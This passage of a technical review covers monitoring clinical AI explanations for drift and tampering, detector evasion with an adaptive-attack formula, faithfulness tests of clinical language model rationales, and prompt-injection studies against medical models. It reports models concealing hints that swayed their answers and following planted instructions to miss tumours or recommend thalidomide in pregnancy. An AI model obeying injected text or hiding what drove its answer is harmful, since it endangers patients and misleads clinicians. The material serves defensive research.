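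A copied model costs the vendor money and helps attackers. The adversarial search for misleading heatmaps needs gradients, which an attacker can compute from a good copy. Bortsova and colleagues found that attacks on predictions carried over from one medical imaging model to another much more easily when both started from the same kind of public network, and less easily when the models had different training data. They advise developers not to disclose design specifications, but provenance records and bills of materials contain these details. Vendors should therefore share those records with hospitals and auditors in confidence.

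Explanations can also reveal patients' private information. A system that explains a result by showing similar past cases displays its training data directly. Attributions may leak information less directly. Models tend to fit the patients they were trained on more closely than new ones, so an unusually steady explanation could be a sign that a person was in the training set. The log can also leak information if it contains the hash of a short record, such as age, sex and three diagnoses, because anyone who can read the log could try every combination until the hash matches. Adding a secret random value to the record before hashing prevents this.

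A hospital can reduce these risks by limiting queries per account and showing clinicians a coarse, rounded overlay. Auditors need the raw heatmaps, because rounding can hide the differences they are looking for. The hospital should keep these heatmaps in storage that only auditors can read.

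## Monitoring explanations in a working hospital

A hospital that stores its raw explanations can also monitor them while the system is in use. It can compare thousands of explanations to find explanation drift, or check individual scans for manipulation. Drift is easier to detect because it affects the explanations for many patients. Manipulated scans are very rare, so most alarms from a detector that checks single scans will be false.

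### An emergency department at the start of COVID-19

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, tracked a model's explanations through a sudden change in patients. They used data from 82,402 adult visits to the emergency department of Southampton General Hospital between April 2019 and April 2020. Their model, a set of decision trees, used age, mode of arrival, the complaint, vital signs and earlier diagnoses to predict at triage whether the hospital would admit the patient. They trained it on the first 40,309 visits and tested it on 37,367 visits before the UK's first lockdown and 4,726 after the lockdown began.

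They calculated SHAP attributions for every visit and converted them into shares:

$$s_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|}.$$

If arriving by ambulance adds 20 points to a patient's risk, age adds 15 and a normal breathing rate subtracts 5, their shares of the total, ignoring signs, are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The researchers averaged these shares for each week. Without this conversion, all the attributions would have grown when the admission rate jumped, hiding the changes in individual features.

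The shares of breathing rate, mode of arrival and "triage discriminator" (a detailed code for the patient's symptoms) rose around the start of the pandemic, while those of the two complaint fields and of the number of existing illnesses fell. This was partly because fewer people walked in with minor injuries and partly because of how staff recorded cases. The hospital's software had no code for COVID-19 at first, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and recorded specific signs, such as low blood oxygen, under the discriminator.

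The model's AUC fell from 0.856 before the lockdown to 0.826 after it. In the first weeks of March 2020, patients' behaviour and the hospital's routines had already changed, but the AUC had not fallen measurably. This delay is the study's best argument for monitoring explanations as well as accuracy. Average precision, another common measure, even rose during the pandemic because the hospital admitted a larger share of its patients.

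The study was retrospective, and the researchers picked out the features that had changed most after the event. They set no alarm threshold, so the number of false alarms the method would have raised is unknown. Breathing rate's share had also peaked in December 2019, perhaps because of flu. Shares always add up to 100%, so some features may have lost share only because others gained it. A hospital also knows within hours whether it has admitted a patient, so it could check this model's accuracy every week without explanations. An early warning would be much more useful for a model that predicts whether a patient will develop cancer within five years, but the study does not cover such a case.

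A newer study comes closer to live use. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a similar model on visits to a hospital in Perth, Western Australia, in 2016 and 2017. They then tested it quarter by quarter on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, as if it had been running all that time. To measure how far each input had moved, they used the population stability index (PSI). With $q_i$ for the share of patients in category $i$ before and $p_i$ for the share now, it is

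$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

If walk-ins drop from 70% to 50% of patients, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.17. A PSI above 0.25 counts as a large change, and the PSI for patients' main complaint exceeded 0.25 in all but one quarter.

The AUC averaged 0.875, slightly better than on the original data, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have seen no problem. But the model's forecast of bed demand, almost exact at first, was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. Retraining the model every three or six months reduced the error to between 4 and 4.5 beds. Williams and colleagues used SHAP only to rank features over the whole period, so their simulation does not show whether the explanations would have given an earlier warning.

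### A classifier that compares old and new explanations

With weekly charts, somebody still has to judge whether a line has moved. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, hands that judgement to a second model, which he calls an explanation shift detector. A hospital could run it like this:

1. Take records from a period when the risk model worked well, leaving out those used to train it, and compute their attributions. Label them "old".
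2. Compute the attributions for this month's patients and label them "new".
3. Train a simple classifier on part of both groups to tell old from new by the attributions alone.
4. Measure the classifier's AUC on the remaining records.

This AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen new explanation a higher "new" score than a randomly chosen old one. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, treats a value of about 0.5 as a sign that the model is behaving as before. A value clearly above 0.5 signals drift, and the classifier's weights show which features are responsible.

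Suppose a model adds 10 points for patients over 75 and 10 points for patients with raised creatinine. Last year, 60% of patients were over 75 and 20% had raised creatinine. This year those percentages are reversed, and in both years the two features are unrelated. The distribution of predictions is the same in both years, with 12% of patients scoring 20 points, 56% scoring 10 and 32% scoring 0, but the distribution of attributions changes. Measured against last year's average, being over 75 is worth +4 points and being younger is worth −6. Last year 60% of patients had the +4, and this year only 20% do. The best possible classifier for telling the two years' patients apart by their attributions would reach an AUC of 0.79.

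An input monitor would also detect this change, but it would react to changes that don't matter as well. If the hospital renumbers its wards and the model doesn't use the ward number, the inputs change while the attribution for the ward stays at zero.

Watching each input separately can also miss a change in how the inputs vary together. Mougan Navarro trained a model to predict the product of two features, $x_1x_2$, then made the features slightly correlated (0.2) without changing either one's distribution. With 50,000 samples, standard tests on the inputs detected no significant change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while the same tests on the attributions gave p-values below $10^{-147}$. Each feature is credited with half of the product, so its average attribution rises from 0 to 0.1. The average prediction rises from 0 to 0.2, so watching the predictions would also have revealed the change.

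| Change | Inputs, one at a time | Predictions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward numbers change, and the model ignores them | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Fewer patients over 75, more with raised creatinine | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Two features that the model multiplies become correlated | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Same patients, but different outcomes | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

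The last row describes concept drift. If a hospital starts treating mild pneumonia at home, the same kinds of patients arrive and the model gives the same predictions for the same reasons, but fewer of those patients are admitted. Mougan Navarro acknowledges that his detector can't detect this without the true outcomes. When outcomes are available, explanations can help narrow down the cause. Duckworth and colleagues suggest that if accuracy falls while the SHAP shares stay the same, the link between features and outcomes has probably changed.

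In experiments, the detector was reliable but not much better than simpler methods. Mougan Navarro gradually increased the correlation between two synthetic features and measured how closely each monitor tracked it. His detector's score had a correlation of 0.99 with the change, compared with 0.96 for the same kind of classifier trained on predictions and 0.18 for one trained on inputs. When a new group of people gradually appeared in real, nonmedical data, a plain statistical test on the inputs did as well as his detector (0.99 and 0.98).

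A hospital that adopts the method should keep SHAP's reference patients fixed. If the software replaces them every month, the attributions will drift for that reason alone. The hospital should also try more than one type of classifier. Mougan Navarro mostly used logistic regression, which detects a change in the average attribution but can miss attributions that become more extreme in both directions.

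The method was designed for tables of data. To use it on X-rays, a hospital could reduce each heatmap to a few numbers, such as the share of heat inside the lungs, the position of the hottest point and the size of the marked area, and give those to the classifier.

### Drift that leaves the ranking unchanged

Many monitoring tools track something cruder than the full set of attributions, such as a list of the most important features. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found that this list often stays the same while a model gets worse. None of their data were medical. The datasets covered household spending, loan applicants, criminal defendants and crime in US communities, and one was synthetic. Zafar et al. trained two kinds of tree model on each dataset and usually created the drift themselves by adding noise to the test records.

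On the synthetic data, noise lowered a random forest's AUC from 0.947 to 0.846, but the five features with the highest average SHAP values and their order did not change. When the researchers altered age and race in the data on defendants, the share of people the model wrongly flagged rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other group. Age was not among the top five SHAP features before or after the change, so an auditor who checked only that list would have missed the harm.

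Zafar and colleagues blame SHAP for explaining one case at a time by altering the data around it. That describes LIME better than TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP they used. A simpler explanation is that ranking the averages discards most of the information. If creatinine's average attribution falls from 12 points to 8 and the next feature's is 7, the ranking does not change, but Duckworth and colleagues' weekly shares would probably show the drop. The experiment is therefore good evidence against monitoring only the ranking, but weaker evidence about Mougan Navarro's detector, which uses every patient's attributions.

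Their own proposal combines several signals and calls for an audit if any one of them fires. One signal is a small decision tree trained to imitate the model, which changed much more than the SHAP rankings did. The audit alarm went off in all 22 runs, including one in which the model's AUC did not change. The researchers included no runs without drift, so the results don't show whether the alarm would stay silent when there is none. They acknowledge that false alarms and alert fatigue still need testing.

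### Deciding when a change is large enough

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that every monitor should be a statistical test with a stated error rate. They point out that few AI tools in healthcare have any surveillance plan, and that clinicians who check performance occasionally may notice a decline only after it has harmed patients.

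They separate two questions. The first test asks whether the data have changed, and for changes in the inputs it needs no outcomes. If it finds a change, a second test asks whether the model's performance $M$ has dropped by more than an acceptable amount $\tau$ between time 0 and time 1:

$$H_0:\ M_0-M_1\le\tau\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ M_0-M_1>\tau.$$

This approach does need outcomes, so the paper calls it label-efficient rather than label-free. It can require many confirmed cases. Suppose accuracy has dropped from 90% to 85% and the hospital tolerates a drop of 2 points. The hospital would need about 1,500 confirmed diagnoses from before the drop and another 1,500 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the drop is too large, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Testing for a change in the data first helps the hospital decide when this work is worthwhile and which patients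 to check.

The same thinking applies to the AUC of an explanation shift detector. If nothing has changed and the hospital scores $n$ old and $n$ new explanations that were not used to train the detector, the AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{6n}$. With 500 of each, this is 0.018, so a value above roughly 0.54 would be surprising. With 20,000 of each, even 0.506 would be surprising. A busy hospital will therefore get statistically significant alarms for trivial changes, so it should also require a minimum AUC, such as 0.60.

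Repeated testing adds false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate produces between two and three false alarms a year, and testing 20 features separately every week produces about 52. Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that control false alarms across all the tests. Mougan Navarro tests all the attributions at once, which reduces the number of tests.

### Looking for one manipulated scan

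A single forged scan among thousands will not noticeably change any of these averages. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) check each image separately by adding random noise and measuring how much the prediction changes. A typical attack alters an image just enough to change the diagnosis, so noise tends to disrupt the carefully chosen pattern and restore the original prediction. An unaltered image usually gets almost the same score with and without the noise.

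If $t$ is the change in the score, the suggested threshold is

$$\theta = 2\cdot\mathrm{std}(t),$$

with the standard deviation measured on clean images. Suppose it is 0.04, so the threshold is 0.08. A clean X-ray with a disease score of 0.90 might drop to 0.88 with noise, a change of 0.02. An attacked copy with a score of 0.45 might return to 0.85, a change of 0.40, which sets off the alarm. To avoid acting on one unlucky sample, the software adds noise eight times and uses the median.

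The researchers tested the method on children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina, using three networks and four standard attacks. On average, the method detected 94.8% of the attacked images and raised a false alarm for 3.0% of the clean ones. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for one attack on retinal photographs.

These averages leave out attacks that failed to change the diagnosis and images that the network had already misdiagnosed. When the researchers included both for one network on chest X-rays, the detector caught 86.1% of attacks. Missing a failed attack does little harm, so the lower figure is not as bad as it looks. The researchers also seem to have chosen the noise strength using the same images they report results on, which would make the detector look somewhat better than it is.

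The detector's main weakness for explanations is that it checks only the prediction. A prediction-preserving perturbation may leave the score at 0.90 with and without noise, even though it has moved the heatmap to the other lung. A hospital could also compare the heatmaps before and after adding noise. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska show a few heatmaps that shift under attack, but do not measure whether such shifts would make a good alarm. Plain gradient maps would probably cause too many false alarms, because random noise rearranges them even in images that have not been attacked.

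Other detectors look for unusual patterns in the attributions. *ML-LOO*, which Yang, Chen and colleagues published in 2020, measures how widely an image's attributions are spread, because the spread tends to differ between attacked and clean images. A simple version for patient records compares each attribution $\phi_i$ with its usual mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ among patients with the same prediction:

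$$D^2=\sum_i\left(\frac{\phi_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

If creatinine contributes 3 points on average with a standard deviation of 2, a patient for whom it contributes 11 is four standard deviations above the mean, and this feature alone adds 16 to $D^2$. The record may be forged, or the patient may have a rare kidney disease. Many of the detector's false alarms will therefore be for unusual patients, whose explanations clinicians may most want to see.

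### Whether an attacker can get round the detector

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska write that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their method. They argue that noise destroys information and that an attack that survives it is hard to make, but they report no attempt to make one. They concede that the method would be weaker against an attacker who adds a whole patch to the image, though they expect a radiologist to see the patch.

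Similar claims have often turned out to be wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detectors with attacks tailored to each one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues did the same to thirteen defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). One of the thirteen also added noise to the image and measured how the model's outputs changed.

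The obvious attack on the new detector includes the noise in the search. For a false diagnosis $c'$ and random noise samples $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_m$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal L\big(f(x+\delta+\eta_j),\,c'\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i|\delta_i|\le\epsilon.$$

The result is an image that keeps its false diagnosis when the detector adds noise.

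The attacks in the experiment were easy to detect because they stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed. An attacker who pushes the image further past the boundary between two diagnoses gets a wrong diagnosis that is more stable under noise. If the boundary were flat, moving an image 0.06 beyond it would keep about 98% of the noisy copies on the wrong side, since the detector's usual noise has a standard deviation of 0.03. On a small greyscale image, the limit of two grey levels per pixel in Repetto and colleagues' test would allow almost thirty times that distance. But real boundaries are curved. In the experiment, noise returned nearly all the attacked images to their original diagnosis, whereas with a flat boundary it would have returned only about half. The attacker will therefore need to move the image more than 0.06 past the boundary, and finding out how much more requires a test.

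Detectors that use attribution patterns have the same problem, because an attacker can try to produce a normal-looking pattern. Zhang and colleagues came close to this in experiments on chest X-rays, where they reversed diagnoses while keeping the heatmaps similar to the originals.

A detector that a determined attacker can beat may still be useful. It stops people who run standard attack software without knowing about the detector, and it makes it harder for other attackers to find an attack that works. But a hospital should not count on the 94.8% against an attacker who knows how the detector works.

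### Twenty false alarms a day

Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 scans a day, and 1 in 10,000 has been manipulated. The detector catches 95% of the manipulated scans and raises a false alarm for 2% of the others. It then produces 0.02 × 999.9, or about 20, false alarms a day, but only 0.095 real ones, which is one every ten or eleven days. The probability that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.95\times0.0001}{0.95\times0.0001+0.02\times0.9999}\approx0.0047,$$

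or about 1 in 212. With the 3.0% false alarm rate from the experiment, it would be about 1 in 317.

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, staff will spend about 100 minutes a day on alarms and almost 18 hours for every manipulated scan they find. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99.5% of the time. Busy staff would very likely learn this and dismiss the rare real alarm along with the false ones.

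The rate of 1 in 10,000 is a guess, and probably too high, because the published attacks come from research and not from hospitals. At a rate of 1 in a million, only about 1 alarm in 21,000 would be real.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more of the manipulated scans. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to drop to about 1 in 10,500 scans, and the hospital would struggle to verify a rate that low. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would have to run about 30,000 clean scans without a single alarm, far more than the 624 images in the chest X-ray test set in Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's experiment.

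A second check works better if it uses different evidence. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real alarms and only 1% of the false ones. False alarms then fall from 20 a day to 0.2, and staff see one alarm every three or four days. About 30% of those alarms are real. Running the same detector again would achieve much less, because a grainy image that caused a false alarm the first time will probably cause another. A grainy image might also set off two different detectors, so the hospital should measure how often they fail together.

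The most useful second check compares the image with a copy from the scanner, or its hash with the logged one. This takes few resources and almost never raises a false alarm, so the hospital should run it on every scan, not only as a second check. The noise detector is then needed only for changes made before the first hash is logged, such as those made by malicious software on the scanner.

A hospital can learn more from the number of alarms in a day than from any single alarm. If false alarms average 20 a day, most days will have between 11 and 29. An intruder who manipulates 40 scans in one day would push the total to nearly 60. Altering one patient's scan would not noticeably change the count, so the hospital still depends on the second check for targeted attacks.

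### An attack, a new scanner or different patients

A drift alarm usually has an innocent cause. Dolin and colleagues list changes in patients, equipment, clinical practice and the way staff collect data as possible causes. To find the cause, the hospital can hold one part of the pipeline constant at a time.

Monitoring starts with the reference set, whose images never change. If rerunning them produces different explanations, the model, the explanation method or the preprocessing must have changed. The most likely reason is an unannounced update, and the file hashes will show whether someone has replaced a component.

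If the model's explanations for the reference set are the same as before, the incoming data have changed. For images, a technician can scan a phantom, a plastic object that imitates tissue. If the phantom's heatmap has changed, the likely cause is the scanner or its software. If it hasn't, the patients are probably different, and the hospital can check which groups of patients have changed. *ShapShift* (2026) presents a method that traces a change in a model's average prediction to particular subgroups, although its tests use nonmedical data.

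| What the hospital sees | New scanner or software | Changed population | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Sudden, on the day of an installation or update | Gradual or seasonal, sometimes sudden in an epidemic | Any, and often unrelated to a known event |
| Who is affected | Every patient on one machine | Patients who share an age group, illness or referral route | A few patients with no clinical link, or all cases after a tampered update |
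| Phantom | Changes | Stays the same | Usually stays the same |
| Copy from the scanner or logged hash | Matches | Matches | Does not match if someone altered the file after the first hash |
| Other records | Service log explains it | Admission figures and laboratory results move too | Unexplained logins or file changes |

Only the mismatched file is strong evidence of an attack, and even that can come from software that legitimately rewrites an image. The hospital can use the other signs to decide where to look first. An attacker could time an attack to coincide with an installation, so some cases may be attacks even when most of the drift has a known cause.

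The comparison should use a fixed period as its baseline. If the software compares each month only with the month before, someone who tampers with a few more records every month may never cause a change large enough to notice. When the hospital accepts a new scanner or a change in its patient population as normal, a named person should approve the new baseline and keep the old one.

### What to do after an alarm

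The plan has to work on a busy ward at night. In Help Net Security's *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (2026), Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven says that hospital staff work around security controls that get in the way. He describes "break-glass" access, which lets a clinician open a locked record in an emergency, with the hospital auditing the decision afterwards. The same arrangement suits AI results that have been withheld.

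1. **Hide the explanation.** The display replaces the heatmap or bar chart with a short notice that a check is under way. This costs little, since heatmaps have done little to help clinicians spot a model's errors, and it can happen automatically after a single alarm. The software must keep the hidden explanation and all the files behind it as evidence.

2. **Keep or withhold the prediction.** If only the overlay fails its check, the prediction can stay. If the image, the record or the model fails, the display should withhold the prediction too, with break-glass access for emergencies. An unconfirmed alarm from a noise detector is not enough to withhold it, because more than 99% of those alarms are false. For a triage tool, the scan should keep any urgent flag it already has until a person has looked at it. Otherwise, somebody who can set off the alarm can delay the care of a chosen patient.

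3. **Recompute.** A separate computer repeats the explanation from the logged files and settings. If it matches the stored one within the tolerance, someone may still have altered the image before the first log entry, so the next check is a copy from the scanner or a repeat blood test.

4. **Review.** A radiologist or another clinician reads the case without the AI result. If the reading differs from what the ward acted on, the treating doctor needs to know immediately, before anyone has worked out the cause. Meanwhile, a technician looks for other cases from the same machine, account and software version. If the alarm concerns drift, the hospital also needs confirmed outcomes to see whether the predictions have become worse.

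5. **Report.** Confirmed tampering goes to the hospital's security and patient safety teams and to the vendor, who can warn other hospitals that use the same model. False alarms need a record as well, with their cause. If half of them come from one portable X-ray machine, the hospital can set a separate threshold for that machine, after checking that the detector still catches manipulated images from it.

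The hospital should rehearse the plan by inserting a few manipulated test scans, clearly separated from real patients' records, and timing how long it takes someone to notice them. These tests also give reviewers some alarms caused by actual manipulation, so they are less tempted to dismiss every alarm.

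## Testing the written reasons of clinical language models

The monitoring methods above work on numbers, such as attributions or the share of heat inside the lungs. A written rationale is generated text, so the metrics for heatmaps do not apply to it. A hospital can test a rationale by changing the question or the record, running the model again and checking whether the answer and the reasons change as they should.

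In an invented case, a 58-year-old man becomes breathless a week after a knee replacement. His left calf is swollen, his pulse is 112 and his oxygen level is 91%. The model's diagnosis is a probable pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). Its stated reasons are the operation, the swollen calf and a raised D-dimer (a blood marker of clotting).

If a model gives its answer first, the reasons it writes afterwards come too late to influence that answer. Many systems therefore have the model write its reasoning first, as a "chain of thought", and then generate the answer from the question and the reasoning together. However, *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) reports that chains of thought often lowered accuracy on questions about medical images, compared with asking for the answer directly.

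### Rewording the question

In the first test, the tester rewords the case without changing any clinical fact, for example as "A man of 58 had his knee replaced last week and is now short of breath". The tester runs each version several times because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single pair of runs can't show whether a difference comes from the rewording or from chance.

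It is better to compare the rationales by listing the findings each one cites. Comparing them word by word would be misleading, since two sentences can give the same reason without sharing a word. If the first rationale cites the operation, the calf and the D-dimer, and the second cites the operation, the calf and the pulse, they share two of four findings, an overlap of 0.5.

Low overlap is a reason to look closer, but the model may have picked different items from a list of good reasons. Even high overlap is weak evidence of fidelity, because a model can repeat the same textbook reasons for every embolism.

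Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, measured a related effect on two models that answer questions about radiology images. They reworded the models' own reasoning without changing any clinical fact and asked for the answer again. The answer changed in 1.7% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 2.8% for MedGemma. These rates are a useful baseline for the tests below, which do change the facts.

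### Planting a misleading hint

In the second test, the tester adds a remark such as "a colleague suspects pneumonia". If the answer switches to pneumonia but the rationale cites only the breathlessness and the low oxygen, the rationale has left out the remark that changed the answer.

The idea goes back to Turpin and colleagues in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they put misleading patterns into the examples in a prompt, and the models followed them without mentioning them in their explanations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked whether reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, disclose the hints they use. They reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that the models do not always do so.

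In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for medicine. They gave three commercial models 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and added a line naming a wrong option as correct.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Rationales that mentioned the hint |
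|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

Claude followed the wrong hint about as often as the other models, so its openness did not make it safer. The hint was also blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat "the correct answer is B" as something the user wants. That differs from being swayed by a colleague's remark in a long record.

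In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 1,804 medical questions with seven subtler kinds of hint. The open model QwQ-32B acknowledged the hint in up to 84% of cases, while GPT-4o did so in 20% to 30%. The average acknowledgment rate fell below 10% for two kinds of hint. One of these, a reference to the model's own earlier response, rarely changed the answer but often went unmentioned.

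These percentages are probably shares of the cases in which the model followed a hint, which is the more useful measure. Ji and colleagues' formula, as printed, instead divides by all the hinted questions. Under that formula, a model that never followed a hint would score zero, and a score of 84% would require following hints at least 84% of the time. But QwQ-32B followed hints less often than average.

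Researchers also disagree about whether a rationale that omits the hint is necessarily unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In the example, the colleague's remark might lead the model to give more weight to the low oxygen, and the rationale would then report that weighing correctly. This is a fair objection to calling every such rationale a fabrication, but the doctor would still want to know that the model's answer was "embolism" until somebody mentioned pneumonia.

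### Removing the cited finding

The third test deletes a finding that the rationale cites, here the swollen calf, and asks again. Afolabi and colleagues did this systematically. Each step of the model's reasoning had to include an exact quotation from the question, and they blacked out one quotation at a time. With $\hat y_i$ for the original answer to question $i$, $T_i$ for the number of steps and $\hat y_i^{(-t)}$ for the answer without the text behind step $t$, they calculated

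$$\text{causal density}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathbf 1\big[\hat y_i^{(-t)}\neq\hat y_i\big].$$

Each deletion of a step counts as 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it didn't, and a question's score is the average over its steps. If a rationale has four steps and the answer changes for only one of the four deletions, the question scores 0.25. The average over the 100 questions was about 0.10 for each of the three models, so on average about 90% of a question's deletions left the answer unchanged.

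This is less serious than it sounds, because the man's operation and sudden breathlessness suggest an embolism even without any mention of his calf, and a good doctor wouldn't change the diagnosis either. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower bound on the influence of the reasoning. A tester should also delete all the cited findings together, because if the answer stays the same, it did not depend on any of them.

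Their other conclusion, that deletions improved predictions more often than they harmed them, does not fit their own accuracy figures, which fell by 1 to 5 points after deletions. The conclusion compares the share of wrong answers that deletions corrected with the share of correct answers that they spoiled, but these two groups of answers differ greatly in size. ChatGPT, for example, answered 92 questions correctly and 8 wrongly. Suppose deletions spoiled 5% of its correct answers and corrected 33% of its wrong ones. The correction rate would be much higher, yet ChatGPT would lose about 4.6 correct answers and gain only 2.6. These hypothetical rates roughly reproduce its published results.

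Deleting findings that the rationale does not cite is just as important. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each piece of information affects a model's answers with how often the explanations mention it. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival influenced Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than anything else, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. Across 30 questions, GPT-3.5 had a moderate fidelity score of 0.50, but the uncertainty range was 0.18 to 0.77, so 30 questions are too few to rank models.

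Bhowal and Mahanta kept the question the same but changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the side of the body or the severity of a finding. They then checked whether the model's answer changed to the one the edited text implied. They first presented the edited text as outside evidence, then inserted it as if the model had just written it.

| Model | Answer followed the edit, shown as evidence | Answer followed the edit, inserted as the model's own words |
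|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | 33.3% | 73.5% |
| MedGemma | 55.9% | 61.6% |

The same edit made LLaVA-Med look unfaithful in one version of the test and mostly faithful in the other, so a vendor that reports such a score should say how it delivered the edit. Both models followed changes between left and right less reliably than any other kind of change, so a rationale about the left lung can end in an answer about the right one.

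The second column suggests that the written reasoning usually does influence the answer. This is compatible with the hint experiments, though it may seem to contradict them, because a hint can shape the reasoning, and the reasoning can then shape the answer, without the hint appearing in the text. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) concludes that testers should measure fidelity by intervening, not by scoring the finished text.

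### Checking every source and chart entry

The fourth test compares each claim with its source. In the example, the laboratory system has no D-dimer result for this man, so the model either made up the one it cited or took it from another patient's note.

Ordinary software can do much of this checking if the model must attach a chart entry's identifier to every finding. The software fetches the entry and compares its patient, date, value and unit with those in the finding. Afolabi and colleagues require exact quotations, which serve the same purpose for free text because a simple text search can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source.

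Published sources take more effort to check. Software can look up whether a guideline exists, but someone still has to confirm that the cited passage supports the claim and applies to this patient, and that no newer version has replaced it. A real guideline on preventing clots after surgery, for example, doesn't support a claim about how to diagnose them. This is worth doing because, as described earlier, physicians resisted wrong advice far less often when it came with a citation.

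Reasons that pass this test are true, but they may not be the ones that produced the answer. The test also assumes that the chart and the library can be trusted, but an attacker can write in both.

### Instructions hidden in scans and records

A language model receives its instructions and the patient's data as one stream of input. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines prompt injection as an attack that adds text to this stream so that the model interprets it as instructions rather than data. The attack is direct if the text is in the user's own question, and indirect if it is in material the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a referral letter, a web page or a scan.

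*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four vision-language models, which read images and text together, on images of 18 patients with confirmed cancer. The images included CT scans, endoscopy pictures and photographs of skin. The researchers planted instructions telling the models to overlook the tumour.

| Model | Lesions missed without injection | Lesions missed with injection |
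|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These models are more than two years old and weren't good at finding tumours even without an attack, but later models still have the problem. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations with injections, compared with 4 of 108 without them, and in 75 conversations the bad advice persisted in a later turn. The team then tried to make three flagship models of 2025 recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman, and succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts. Some of the injections included invented studies and guidelines, so the advice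 could come with a convincing but false reason.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested models' reasons as well as their answers. On 100 clips of surgical video, false text shown throughout each clip lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 50% and GPT-o4-mini-high's from 65% to 24%. For ten clips with visible bleeding, the models also had to describe its colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro got everything right without an attack, but under attack it was right on 73% to 90% of the descriptions and 77% of the verdicts.

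The researchers infer that the injected text disrupted the model's perception rather than only overriding its final decision. The written descriptions can't establish this, because the model may have written them to fit the false text. Still, the descriptions often became wrong along with the verdict, which makes an attack harder to spot by reading the rationale. Writing out the steps had mixed effects on accuracy under attack, lowering it from 50% to 37% for GPT-o4-mini-high but raising it from 42% to 67% for Qwen 2.5-VL.

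### What the defences stop

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, compared the main defences on 591 MedQA questions. Each attack inserted one passage into the patient's record to support a wrong answer. Two kinds of passage contained an instruction to the model, and six used persuasion, such as citing an expert consensus.

The figures below are for MDAgents, a system that uses one language model or a team of them for each case, depending on the case's complexity. They show the share of correct answers that changed to the attacker's answer, for each of two underlying models.

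| Defence | How it works | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning | Adds a caution to the model's instructions | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Delimiters | Mark where the record begins and ends | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the task after the record | 25.7% | 55.5% |
| PromptGuard 2 | Blocks records that look manipulated | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| DataSentinel | Blocks records that look manipulated | 18.3% | 37.0% |
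| PromptArmor | Removes suspicious text | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Uses a model trained to obey only trusted instructions | not tested | 54.7% |
| Check against findings | Removes judgements that the findings don't support | 3.7% | 7.4% |

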